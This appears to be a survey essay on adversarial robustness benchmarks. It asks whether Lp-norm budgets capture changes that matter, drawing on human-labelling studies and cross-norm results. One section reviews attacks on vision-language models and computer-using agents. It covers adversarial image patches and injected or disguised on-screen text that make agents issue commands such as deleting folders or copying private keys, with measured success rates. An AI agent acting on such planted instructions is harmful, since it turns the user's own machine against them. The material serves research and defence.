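Many current chatbots are *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text and answer in text. Whether an attacker has to hide a change to an image depends on who else looks at it. Users who want forbidden answers from a chatbot upload the image themselves, so they can send anything they like. Hiding the change matters when one person makes the image and another person, or that person's software, passes it to the model.

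*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) tested such images on four small open models, under budgets much like those of the leaderboards. The attacks were targeted, meaning the attacker had to produce one particular wrong answer. Success generally rose with the budget. FastVLM was moderately vulnerable, with success rates starting at 26%, while Phi-3.5-Vision gave the attacker's answer only about 2% of the time at every budget. Results on one model therefore don't reliably predict results on another.

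Attackers can't compute gradients on commercial models whose weights are secret, so they build the image on other models and hope it transfers. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows altered images that transferred to versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces. The models described a panda as a dog and mentioned elephants when describing a pizza. The researchers chose these examples for display, so the examples show that transfer can happen but not how often. A person who sends a chatbot a photograph of a panda would also notice at once that the answer was about a dog.

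Newer models may be harder to fool in this way. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered both an image and its caption, then asked a model whether the two matched. Small GPT-5 models resisted better than small GPT-4.1 models. On three open models, one of the older attacks tested succeeded between 65% and 91% of the time. Because the attacker changed the caption too, these figures overstate the effect of changing the image alone.

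### Altered patches on an agent's screen

The stakes change when a model can act. A *computer-using agent* carries out a user's task by repeating three steps. It takes a screenshot, a vision-language model chooses the next action, and a program performs that action with mouse clicks, keystrokes or typed commands. The screen can show pictures posted by strangers, and if one of them makes the model output a command, the program may execute it.

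Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, tested altered regions of a screen, which they call malicious image patches. Each patch was part of a desktop wallpaper or the picture in a social media post, and it filled about a seventh of the screen. They allowed an L-infinity change of up to 25/255 inside the patch and no change outside it. This limit is about three times the one on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and six times the one on ImageNet's, and they chose it to keep the change imperceptible. In the wallpaper they also faded the change towards the corners, which lowered the average limit to about 3/255.

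The attacker in this experiment needs the model to write out a complete malicious program word for word, rather than just give a wrong label. The program either fills the computer's memory or opens a pornographic website. Patches built for one request and one screen never worked on new screens. Patches built on a dozen requests and a dozen screens worked every time on new ones when the model always chose its most likely next word, and 75% to 90% of the time when it chose words with ordinary randomness. After the researchers replaced the software that labels buttons and text on the screen, the patches still worked 40% to 98% of the time when the model always chose its most likely next word.

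But the attacker must build the patch against the model the agent uses. Aichberger and colleagues built one patch against three versions of Meta's open Llama 3.2 Vision at once, and it succeeded over 90% of the time on each. It never worked on a fourth version, even though that version was the base model of one of the three. The researchers also placed the patch directly in screenshots, so they did not test whether it still works after a website processes an uploaded image.

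In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) put patches on real web pages that they controlled, which the agents visited through a browser. They built a separate patch for each of five open models, with a budget of about 32/255 within a fixed rectangle. They ran 600 cases with 15 malicious goals, such as copying a private key or deleting a folder, and recorded how far each attack got.

| Model | Model output the attacker's command | Agent's software accepted it | Command took effect |
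|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS was the only target on which no attack took effect, yet an evaluation of model outputs alone would have ranked it the easiest. Much of the gap between output and effect came from wrongly formatted commands, misplaced clicks and agents that returned to their task. The overall figure of 20.3% could still overstate how well the attacks work, since every harmless task in the experiment already required the agent to open a terminal, where the malicious command had to be entered.

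In a separate check, the patch produced the command in 11 of 12 trials at the position it was built for, and in none of 96 trials after the researchers moved it. A page whose layout shifts with the size of the browser window would defeat such a patch. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) describes an attack developed on many rearrangements of a page to address this problem. Sensitivity to position may therefore be a weakness of one method that attackers can overcome.

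### Text that anyone can read

An attacker can also mislead an agent by writing the instruction in plain words, without access to the model's weights. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) put readable text in images and measured how often commercial models called a tool as the text directed. With the text in its most effective position, success rates ranged from 47% to 85% across Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The median successful attack took 17 steps against Claude, 12 against GPT-5.5 and one against Gemini.

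The researchers then made the text harder to notice. As they faded it into the colour of the page, success on Claude and GPT-5.5 fell from 47% to zero. Making it very small cut the rate to 7% and 5%. Gemini was less sensitive to size and still followed the text at least 65% of the time. An attacker who uses text against Claude or GPT-5.5 therefore has to choose between hiding it and having it work. Attackers have the most reason to alter pixel values when they need concealment and have the model's weights.

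An attacker doesn't need to keep the change small on a page that only software reads. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1 models a question and a web page containing the answer. They had added instructions to the page telling the model to output a certain word. No person checked the page before the model read it, so the added text didn't need to be subtle. The attack succeeded less often as the models spent longer reasoning.

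If a person might be looking, injected text has to look normal. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five phone agents on 1,111 screens with injected text that passes for other users' ordinary posts and comments, and used ratings of how natural the result looked. A comment under a video can be fully visible and still arouse no suspicion, however much it changes the screen.

An unrelated paper on web agents, also called *MIRAGE* (2026), does study subtle visual changes, and compares them with obvious pop-ups. To judge what a person would notice, it uses LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look to people, and total variation, which measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. It does not use an Lp norm for this purpose.

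### A hard limit or a convenience?

Agents do give attackers a reason to hide that was largely missing in 2018. A poisoned wallpaper or post has to stay up until an agent happens to look at it, and a person who notices something odd before then may delete it. Aichberger and colleagues point out that if agents became as common as chatbots, with hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of machines. An attack that succeeds so rarely needs to stay up for a long time, which makes concealment more valuable.

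Nobody who scrolls past the post has seen the unaltered picture, so the attacker only needs an image that looks unremarkable. That is a looser requirement than staying close to a given original. Aichberger and colleagues chose the picture themselves, and their method lets them replace it if the software that labels the screen interferes. Gilmer and colleagues had this freedom in mind when they wrote that an attacker could pick a different starting point. The leaderboard, by contrast, fixes each starting image and averages the results over all of them.

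An attacker can also give an agent the same instruction through a readable comment instead of altered pixels. Liu and colleagues suggest checks before an agent runs terminal commands or copies files, and these would apply in both cases. Training the part of the model that processes images to resist small changes would address only the altered pixels. The patch experiments also used budgets several times larger than the leaderboard's, so a good score at 4/255 would not show that a model withstands those patches.

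The ad-blocker remains the best counterexample to the 2018 claim. The ad network has to work with someone else's advert, has the classifier's code, and loses something if visitors notice a change. Tramèr and colleagues also measured high success rates with perturbation budgets the size of those used on leaderboards. But an ad network would probably accept faint noise on an advert if the alternative were that nobody saw it. Among the other cases, only the artist faces something close to a hard limit on the size of the change, and the artist is trying to disrupt a model's training.

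Hiding an attack on an agent is useful but not essential, and how useful it is depends on who is watching and how well the alternatives work. Aichberger and colleagues argue that filters are getting better at catching malicious text. If readable instructions stop working, altered pixels may become one of the few methods left to attackers who can obtain the model, and keeping the change small would then matter much more than it does today.

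## Does the budget contain only changes that should not matter?

An Lp norm is a proxy for human judgement about which changes to an image should not matter. It would be a perfect proxy if people kept the original label for every image inside the ball, and if the ball included every change that people would ignore. If harmless changes lie outside the ball, the score is incomplete because the benchmark doesn't test the model on them. A change inside the ball can also turn the picture into something else, and the score is then wrong because the benchmark counts the correct new label as an error.

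### Harmless changes outside the ball

A one-pixel shift is large in every Lp norm because each pixel takes on its neighbour's colour. Nearly every value changes, and values along an edge between dark fur and bright sky change by most of their range.

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) measured the changes in two CIFAR-10 pictures that Engstrom and colleagues had slightly shifted or rotated. A classifier mistook the altered dog for a cat and the altered horse for a truck. In both pictures, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The L2 length of the change was at least 15.8, against a leaderboard budget of 0.5, and the largest change to a single value was at least 0.87, against a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Raising the budget to admit such pictures would not help, because an attacker who may move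 every value by 0.87 of its range can turn almost any image into almost any other.

Two changes of the same size can also look completely different. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replaced the bird in an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, which took a change with an L2 length of 19. They then added random noise of the same length to the original photograph, and describe the result as imperceptibly different. Any L2 budget that permits the noise also permits the pineapple. The same problem will arise in any collection of photographs with small objects in them, since an attacker can cover a small object with a small change. (Florian Tramèr also led the ad-blocker study.)

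The case is stronger for L-infinity than for the other norms. Goodfellow's slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) compare handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of small grey images. Under L0, L2 and L1 (the sum of the absolute changes), some digits of a different class were closer to the original than a noisy copy of the original was. But the pairs of different digits that were closest under L0 and L1 still differed by at least 0.996 of the full range at some pixel. A modest L-infinity budget is therefore too small to turn one real digit into another of a different class. The ball around a digit could still contain changes that matter, because an attacker can build images that are unlike any real digit in the collection.

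Sharif and colleagues tested whether people keep the original label when a change is small. They recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images, with ten labels to choose from. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw attacks that fooled an adversarially trained network but were not meant to mislead people. The last group saw attacks of similar size that were designed to mislead people as well. For L0, a member of the team edited digits by hand. For the other norms, a program produced both kinds of attack, steering them towards high or low *structural similarity*, a measure of image quality that tracks human ratings fairly well.

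| Norm and images | Size of change | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy, attacks aimed at the model | Accuracy, attacks aimed at people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4.5% to 4.9% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The changes in each row are about equally large, but people's accuracy depends heavily on which change they saw. At these sizes, then, the norm alone can't determine whether an image keeps its label. But an L2 change of 6 is twelve times the leaderboard's L2 budget, and an L-infinity change of 0.1 is about three times its L-infinity budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that people might be impossible to fool at lower limits. Their study therefore leaves open whether the leaderboard's balls are small enough to contain only changes that should not matter.

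### Models that miss real changes

An ordinary adversarial example makes a classifier change its label even though the picture still shows the same thing. A classifier can also fail by keeping its label after the picture has been changed to show something else. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input an *invariance adversarial example*, and argue that training classifiers against ordinary adversarial examples makes them more vulnerable to this kind.

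Their argument starts with a definition. A distance is *aligned* with human judgement if, for any image, every picture of the same class is nearer than every picture of a different class. Lp norms are not aligned, as the goldfinch shows. Now take an image x for which alignment fails, and let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : x+\delta \text{ shows a different class}\}$$

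Because alignment fails, some picture of x's own class lies further from x than ε*. Training with a budget below ε* doesn't constrain how the model labels that picture, so the model may mislabel it. If the budget is raised past ε*, the ball includes a picture of another class, and a model that is perfectly robust by the benchmark's definition must mislabel this second picture.

The argument is about the benchmark score. It does not prove that models have to fail, because a classifier that always agreed with people would make neither mistake. With a small budget, a model can get a perfect score and still fail on harmless changes outside the ball. Once the budget passes ε*, the classifier that always agrees with people scores lower than one that ignores the change of class.

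A better distance would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a fully aligned one is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had such a distance could keep one labelled picture of each class and give every new image the label of the nearest, which alignment guarantees is the right one. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier could define the distance between two images as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 otherwise.

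The researchers tested whether real models make these mistakes on MNIST, the only image collection for which developers had trained models to withstand large changes. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes and searched for one close to the test digit. It then moved every pixel of the test digit towards that target as far as an L-infinity budget of 0.3 or 0.4 allowed. A separate L0 version copied over only the groups of pixels that mattered, about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

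Forty people labelled the results, and an attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The L0 program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, and the L-infinity program on 21 at a budget of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. Images made by hand in an image editor succeeded 26% of the time at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, so at the larger budget a person was much better than the program at changing a digit's true class.

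Tramèr and colleagues then ran several classifiers on the digits that people had relabelled. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people on 33% of these digits, and a network adversarially trained at that budget agreed on none. The groups are small, but when the researchers trained a series of networks with different budgets, agreement with people also fell as the budget increased.

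The most striking case is a network with certified robustness by Zhang and colleagues, who had proved that it gives the original test label to at least 87% of test digits under any attack within a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered, the network matched the original label 96% of the time and people's labels 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-made digits, it matched people's labels 12% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's label stays the same, and for many of these digits the label should have changed.

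Tramèr and colleagues use a made-up task to show how a model can ignore meaningful changes and still do well on ordinary test images. The right answer is the sign of one number, which is always +½ or −½. A second number, always +1 or −1, has nothing to do with the meaning of the input, but its sign matches the first number's in nearly all of the cleaned-up data. An attacker who may change each number by up to 0.99 can flip the sign of the first but not the second. A classifier that uses the second number therefore gets almost perfect robust accuracy, while one that uses the first is always right but has zero robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that MNIST contains features like the second number. For example, the number of bright pixels should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in this tidy dataset it predicts 8s fairly well, and small changes to the image barely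 affect it.

The weak point of the MNIST evidence is its large budgets, which let a value move by 0.3 or 0.4 of its range, roughly ten times what the CIFAR-10 leaderboard allows. For photographs, Tramèr and colleagues relied on earlier work. Co and colleagues, for example, had shown that an L-infinity change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower curtain print, but that change is four times the ImageNet leaderboard's budget. Tramèr and colleagues predicted that the trade-off would appear in photographs once developers could train strongly robust models on them, but no such models existed in 2020.

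### Invalid images on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

By 2024 one model was strong enough for a direct check. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used their own model, which topped the leaderboard but misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team labelled the attacked versions of these images and marked each answer as high or low confidence, and GPT-4 did the same. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images.

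Bartoldson and colleagues estimated a human score for the whole test set by assuming that people would correctly label the other 7,371 attacked images, since the model had. This gives an average of 90.46%, so the three people got about 64% of the difficult images right. GPT-4 got 44% of them right, for an overall score of 85.31%.

The remaining error of nearly 10% does not equal the share of invalid adversarial images, because people also misread some of the tiny unaltered pictures, and one person may recognise an image that another does not. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, which is 28% of those the model misclassified and 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the model, because the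 attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. The rest showed nothing clear.

Removing the 727 images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. The team's fitted trends for larger models and better training data also level off near 90%, consistent with the human estimate, although those trends extrapolate far beyond any model the team trained. If the estimate is right, the target on this leaderboard is about 90% rather than 100%.

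Three raters is a very small sample, and they worked on the study and knew that an attack had altered the images. The figure also applies to only one model. Bartoldson and colleagues cite work by Gaziv and colleagues showing that attacks on a robust network mislead people more readily than attacks on an ordinary one. An attack on a weaker model can succeed with faint noise, and has to make a horse look like a bird only when subtler changes fail. So the number of invalid images in a test should grow as models improve.

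The count may also be too low. AutoAttack records a success only when the model's answer differs from the original label. If the ball around an image labeled "dog" contains an image that people would call a cat, and the model still answers "dog", the benchmark counts the model as correct. Tramèr and colleagues found this mistake on MNIST, and Bartoldson and colleagues did not look for it among the 7,371 images that the model got right.

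### Do robust classifiers categorise images as people do?

An imperfect ball would matter less if training on it still brought a model's categories closer to people's. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained at 4/255. For each pair of classifiers, the team ran an automated search over an image generator's inputs for pictures that the two confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "container ship". For every combination of models and classes, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three pictures with the strongest disagreement, which produced 1,008 images.

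Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten judgements for each image. On images built to make a given classifier disagree with another, that classifier matched individual participants' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The majority vote of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers stayed near 50% even when all ten participants agreed on an image.

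These near-chance results are partly built into the method. The two classifiers in each comparison always disagreed, and participants could choose only between their two labels, so every choice matched exactly one of them. The average over the four classifiers therefore had to be 50%, whatever people saw in the pictures. An individual classifier could still have scored much higher or lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The result with human participants therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than its rivals. It does not show that robust classifiers agree with people only half the time on photographs, because the search targeted rare pictures that cause confident disagreement.

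Classifiers that the search had not targeted give better evidence of a general gap, because the design did not fix their average agreement with people at 50%. When the four classifiers labelled images built to make other pairs disagree, they matched people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 models from RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard matched people 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, though a modest relationship could easily go undetected in so small a group.

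The search may have made this gap look larger too. It selected images on which two robust classifiers disagreed, and other models trained similarly may well do badly on the same images. Reznik and colleagues also included no ordinary classifiers, so their results can't show whether adversarial training helped. Work by Golan and colleagues in 2020 suggests that it does. They built images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 on which an ordinary model and a robust one disagreed, and people tended to agree with the robust model. Both findings can be true if adversarial training brings a model's judgments closer to people's but still leaves a gap.

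The generated images were not confined to a ball around any photograph, so Reznik and colleagues stress that their classifiers did not fail by the benchmark's definition. Adversarial training constrains a model's labels near its training images, but it does not directly constrain where the boundary between two classes lies further away. High robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a model will categorise unfamiliar pictures as people do.

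### Replacing the norm with a distance that depends on direction

Researchers have proposed several replacements for Lp norms. One of them, structural similarity, seems to have the same faults. Sharif and colleagues found that a slightly altered image of a horse scored only 0.36 out of 1 for similarity to the original, while two portraits with different actors' faces scored 0.95. Newer distances, such as DreamSim, use neural networks tuned on people's judgements of which images look alike. These match human perception better, but attackers can fool them too, because they are neural networks.

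Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, propose a distance that needs no neural network. Their idea is that a change is dangerous if it moves an image towards pictures of another class, and that its length in other directions hardly matters. They call the measure *projected displacement*, and compute it for ImageNet as follows:

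1. From the training set, choose 50 varied pictures of each of the 1,000 classes.
2. For an image x, draw an arrow from x to each chosen picture of the other 999 classes. There are 49,950 arrows, and each one leads to a picture that certainly has a different label.
3. Take the change δ and measure how far it travels along each arrow. Movement at right angles to the arrow, or away from its tip, counts as zero.
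4. Divide that distance by half the arrow's length. The class presumably changes somewhere before the arrow reaches the other picture, and halfway is a rough guess.
5. The largest of the 49,950 results is the *threat* of δ. A threat of 1 means that the change has gone half of the way to some picture of another class.

Writing x̃ for a chosen picture of another class, the calculation is

$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{\tilde{x}}\;\frac{\max\big(\langle \delta,\;\tilde{x}-x\rangle,\,0\big)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2^{2}}$$

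where the angle brackets multiply the two lists of numbers value by value and add up the products. The same δ can be harmless for one image and dangerous for another, because the arrows start from a different place. Reversing a change also alters its threat, whereas an Lp norm gives δ and −δ the same size.

Muthukumar and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip and four altered versions, each with an L-infinity change of 240/255. Stronger colours had a threat of 0.38, random noise 0.82, and a change that turned the picture into another class 3.16. Motion blur, which leaves the fruit recognisable, had a threat of 1.30, so even in this example a cut-off of 1 would exclude one harmless change.

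They also tried 150 common corruptions, such as noise, blur, compression and fog, on 5,000 photographs. Many of the corruptions were as large in L-infinity as the difference between two photographs of different classes, so no L-infinity budget could separate them from changes of class. Projected displacement separated most of them, about as well as DreamSim did. But they assumed that the corruptions preserve the label and did not check this with people. Their harmful changes were also easy to separate, because each replaced a photograph with one of another class.

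The new distance probably would not help with the harder cases, the invalid images on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. A change inside the leaderboard's ball has an L2 length of at most 1.74, so it can reach a threat of 1 only if one of the chosen pictures of another class lies within about 3.5 of the original. Different photographs are usually much further apart than that, and even the slightly altered copies of a dog and a horse were at least 15.8 from the originals. With a cut-off of 1, nearly all of the 727 invalid images would be classed as harmless. The distance is much more useful for recognizing harmless changes outside the ball than for detecting harmful ones inside it.

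Muthukumar and colleagues rescored six RobustBench models on ImageNet, keeping an L-infinity budget of 16/255 and adding a limit on projected displacement. Every score rose, with the strongest model going from 25% to 32% and XCiT-L12 going from 4% to 17%, which moved it from last place to fifth. The order of the models otherwise hardly changed. Part of the increase may come from a weaker attack, because the team ran AutoAttack under the L-infinity budget alone and then shrank the resulting perturbations to fit the new limit. They acknowledge that an attack designed for the new limit would often find more failures.

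Bartoldson and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for invalid images, in which people check the attacked images and remove those that no longer fit their labels. This requires no new distance metric, but raters would probably have to repeat the work for each strong model, because an attack builds different images for each one.

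## Does robustness inside the budget protect against attacks outside it?

The necessary-condition argument is about models that fail inside the Lp ball. It doesn't show whether models that succeed there also resist attacks outside it. Researchers test this by training a model on one kind of attack and evaluating it on another. Lp training can look good next to an ordinary classifier, which has almost no defence, but poor next to a *specialist*, a model trained on the attack used in the test.

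### Larger budgets

The smallest step outside the ball is a bigger change in the same norm. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers against eight attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. To score a model against an attack A, they ran the attack at six sizes, added up the model's accuracies, and divided by the best accuracies that specialists reached at those sizes:

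$$\text{score}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the model}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of the best specialist}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

On a scale where 100 means matching the specialist models, an ordinary classifier scored 7.3 against L-infinity attacks. Adversarial training at 4/255, the budget on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, raised the score to 72.1, even though the attacks ranged well past that budget. But the protection fades as the attacker's budget grows. Of the six RobustBench models that Muthukumar and colleagues tested on ImageNet at 16/255, the strongest had 25% accuracy.

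A leaderboard score is one point on a curve that starts at a model's clean accuracy and falls as the budget grows. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, drew these curves for 30 robust models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. Their attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model on each of 1,000 test images, so one search gives the accuracy at every budget.

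The order of the models depended partly on the attack budget. When Scionis and colleagues reran AutoAttack at ten budgets, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places under L-infinity, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five under L2. But the main CIFAR-10 ranking, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, changes little when the models are ranked by the area under the whole L-infinity curve instead. Apart from ties, only the top five models change order. A model by Gowal and colleagues, for example, is third at 8/255 and first by area. A higher place on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard therefore usually indicates greater robustness to L-infinity attacks at other budgets too.

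### Other norms

Changing the norm reduces robustness more. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on every model under three norms, regardless of its training norm. For CIFAR-10, the budgets were 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. The table averages their results by training norm, leaving out one L-infinity-trained model that scored 0% throughout.

| Training norm | Models | Accuracy under L-infinity attack | Under L2 attack | Under L1 attack |
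|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 11 | 60.7% | 65.6% | 10.2% |
| L2 | 4 | 37.6% | 73.5% | 33.7% |
| L1 | 1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 1 | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| L0 | 2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

Robustness from L-infinity training carries over almost fully to L2 attacks of this size. Against L1 attacks, the eleven L-infinity models had accuracies between 4.7% and 16.5%, while the model trained on L1 attacks reached 52.0%. Even if an undefended model scored 0% against L1 attacks, L-infinity training would have added at most 16.5 points.

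Two of the models are easier to compare because the same team trained both, using the same small network, a ResNet-18. The L-infinity version scored 57.6% under L-infinity attack, 65.7% under L2 and 5.3% under L1. The L2 version scored 44.1%, 77.1% and 43.1% under the same attacks. It would score 13.5 points lower on the main leaderboard, but its lowest score across the three norms is about eight times as high.

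A rough calculation suggests why L1 attacks succeed. Suppose the loss is linear near the image, with gradient g. An L-infinity attacker then raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute components of g, and an L2 attacker raises it by ε times the Euclidean length of g. An L1 attacker changes only the values with the steepest gradient. Each value can change by at most 1, so a budget of 12 is enough to change 12 values by the full amount.

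If the gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the L2 attack does less than a third of the damage of the L-infinity attack, and the L1 attack does about an eighth. But the L1 attack does more damage than the L-infinity attack when the 12 largest gradients average more than eight times the overall average. L-infinity training reduces the total size of the gradient's components but does little to stop a model from relying heavily on a few of them, and its training images never include a value that has moved by more than eight levels. This is only a partial explanation, because real networks aren't linear over changes as large as those an L1 attack makes.

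Among the eleven L-infinity models, higher accuracy on the leaderboard norm comes with higher accuracy under L2 attack but not under L1 attack. Accuracy under L-infinity attack has a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy under L2 attack, and each extra point at 8/255 comes with about 0.6 extra points under L2. The correlation with accuracy under L1 attack is 0.03. Two models that reached 67.8% at 8/255 kept 10.3% and 11.3% under L1, while a model that reached only 51.1% kept 16.5%, the most of any. Eleven models are a small sample, but an improvement of nearly 17 points in L-infinity accuracy brought no gain under L1.

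On ImageNet, by contrast, models that were more robust in the leaderboard norm, L-infinity, were also more robust outside it. Scionis and colleagues tested ten models, all trained with L-infinity attacks, at budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity, 3.0 for L2 and 40 for L1. The five with the highest L-infinity scores, from 46.0% to 53.9%, scored 20% to 34% under L2 and 35% to 41% under L1. The other five scored 27.7% to 45.2% under L-infinity, and none scored above 7% under L2 or 9% under L1.

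Higher L-infinity robustness doesn't seem to produce the gains outside the budget, though. The models in fifth and sixth place differ by 0.8 points under L-infinity and by 21 points under L2. The model with the highest L-infinity score came fifth under L2, with 20.3%. Something else about these models, such as their architecture or training details, probably matters more. The L2 budget is also relatively harsher on ImageNet, where it is about half the length of a full-budget L-infinity change, than on CIFAR-10, where it is less than a third.

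These cross-norm figures are probably too high. When Scionis and colleagues ran their own set of attacks on the ImageNet model with the top L-infinity score, its L2 accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%, while its L-infinity accuracy stayed at about 54%.

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, estimates a much smaller loss. Ten models from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 L-infinity leaderboard lost an average of 12.3 points when he averaged their scores over several norms, and 23.5 points in each model's worst norm. These numbers are weak evidence for the size of the loss. He lists only one attack for L1, which could easily miss failures that others would find. His L1 budgets go as low as 1, and his L-infinity budgets go as high as 0.3, almost ten times the leaderboard's. His abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but that gap is 11.2 points in his results.

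Scionis and colleagues' results imply a fall of about 50 points from L-infinity to L1 for similar models, so 23.5 is probably too low for an L1 attacker with a budget of 12. The two papers agree on the direction, and both find that models trained on L-infinity are least robust to L1 of the three norms.

### Warps, colour shifts and simulated weather

An attacker may not be working under any pixel norm. Kang and colleagues tested this with six attacks that they called unforeseen, because developers were not supposed to train on them. One was an L1 attack. The other five change images in ways that small pixel budgets rule out:

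- *Elastic* moves pixels to nearby positions along a smooth pattern, so that the picture looks warped.
- *JPEG* alters the numbers that a compressed image file stores instead of the pixels themselves.
- *Fog* sets the parameters of a program that renders fog.
- *Snow* chooses the direction and brightness of simulated snowflakes.
- *Gabor* covers the picture with a striped texture and adjusts its shape.

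In each case an optimiser searches for the version that does the most harm. Random fog and snow hardly affected the classifiers. Optimised snowflakes were fainter than those in heavy random snow but did more damage. The fog and snow scores therefore measure robustness against an opponent who controls the weather in the picture, and they may be a poor guide to driving in bad weather.

The last column of the table is the average of each model's scores against the six attacks. The L2 budgets are for images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

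| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity attacks | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

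In Kang and colleagues' experiments, training at the leaderboard's budget tripled an ordinary classifier's average score against unforeseen attacks and closed about a third of the gap to the specialists, while lowering clean accuracy by 2.8 points. They conclude that existing defences provide little robustness to such attacks, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. Compared with an ordinary model, an Lp-trained one would give real protection against attacks its developers had never considered.

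Further gains in L-infinity robustness stopped helping against the unforeseen attacks, and then hurt. Doubling the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised the L-infinity score by ten points but left the average score against the unforeseen attacks unchanged. Raising the budget to 32/255 cut that average by a quarter. Lower clean accuracy explains some of the fall, since accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy, but clean accuracy fell by only 11% over the same range. Kang and colleagues think the models were fitting L-infinity attacks closely at the expense of everything else.

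L2 training protected better against the unforeseen attacks. The model trained at an L2 budget of 4.7 scored 4.5 points higher on them than the one trained at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, with almost the same L-infinity score and only slightly lower clean accuracy. This fits the CIFAR-10 results, where L2-trained models had the better worst-norm scores. A developer who cared about attacks in general would therefore have reason to train on L2, but would rank lower on the main leaderboard.

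*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is a leaderboard based on this kind of test. It covers 16 CIFAR-10 models and nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The nine types are L1, L2 and L-infinity changes, colour shifts, small displacements of pixels, elastic warps, two kinds of JPEG attack, and changes limited by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. For each attack, the model's accuracy is divided by a specialist's. One ranking uses the average of the 180 ratios, and the other uses the smallest.

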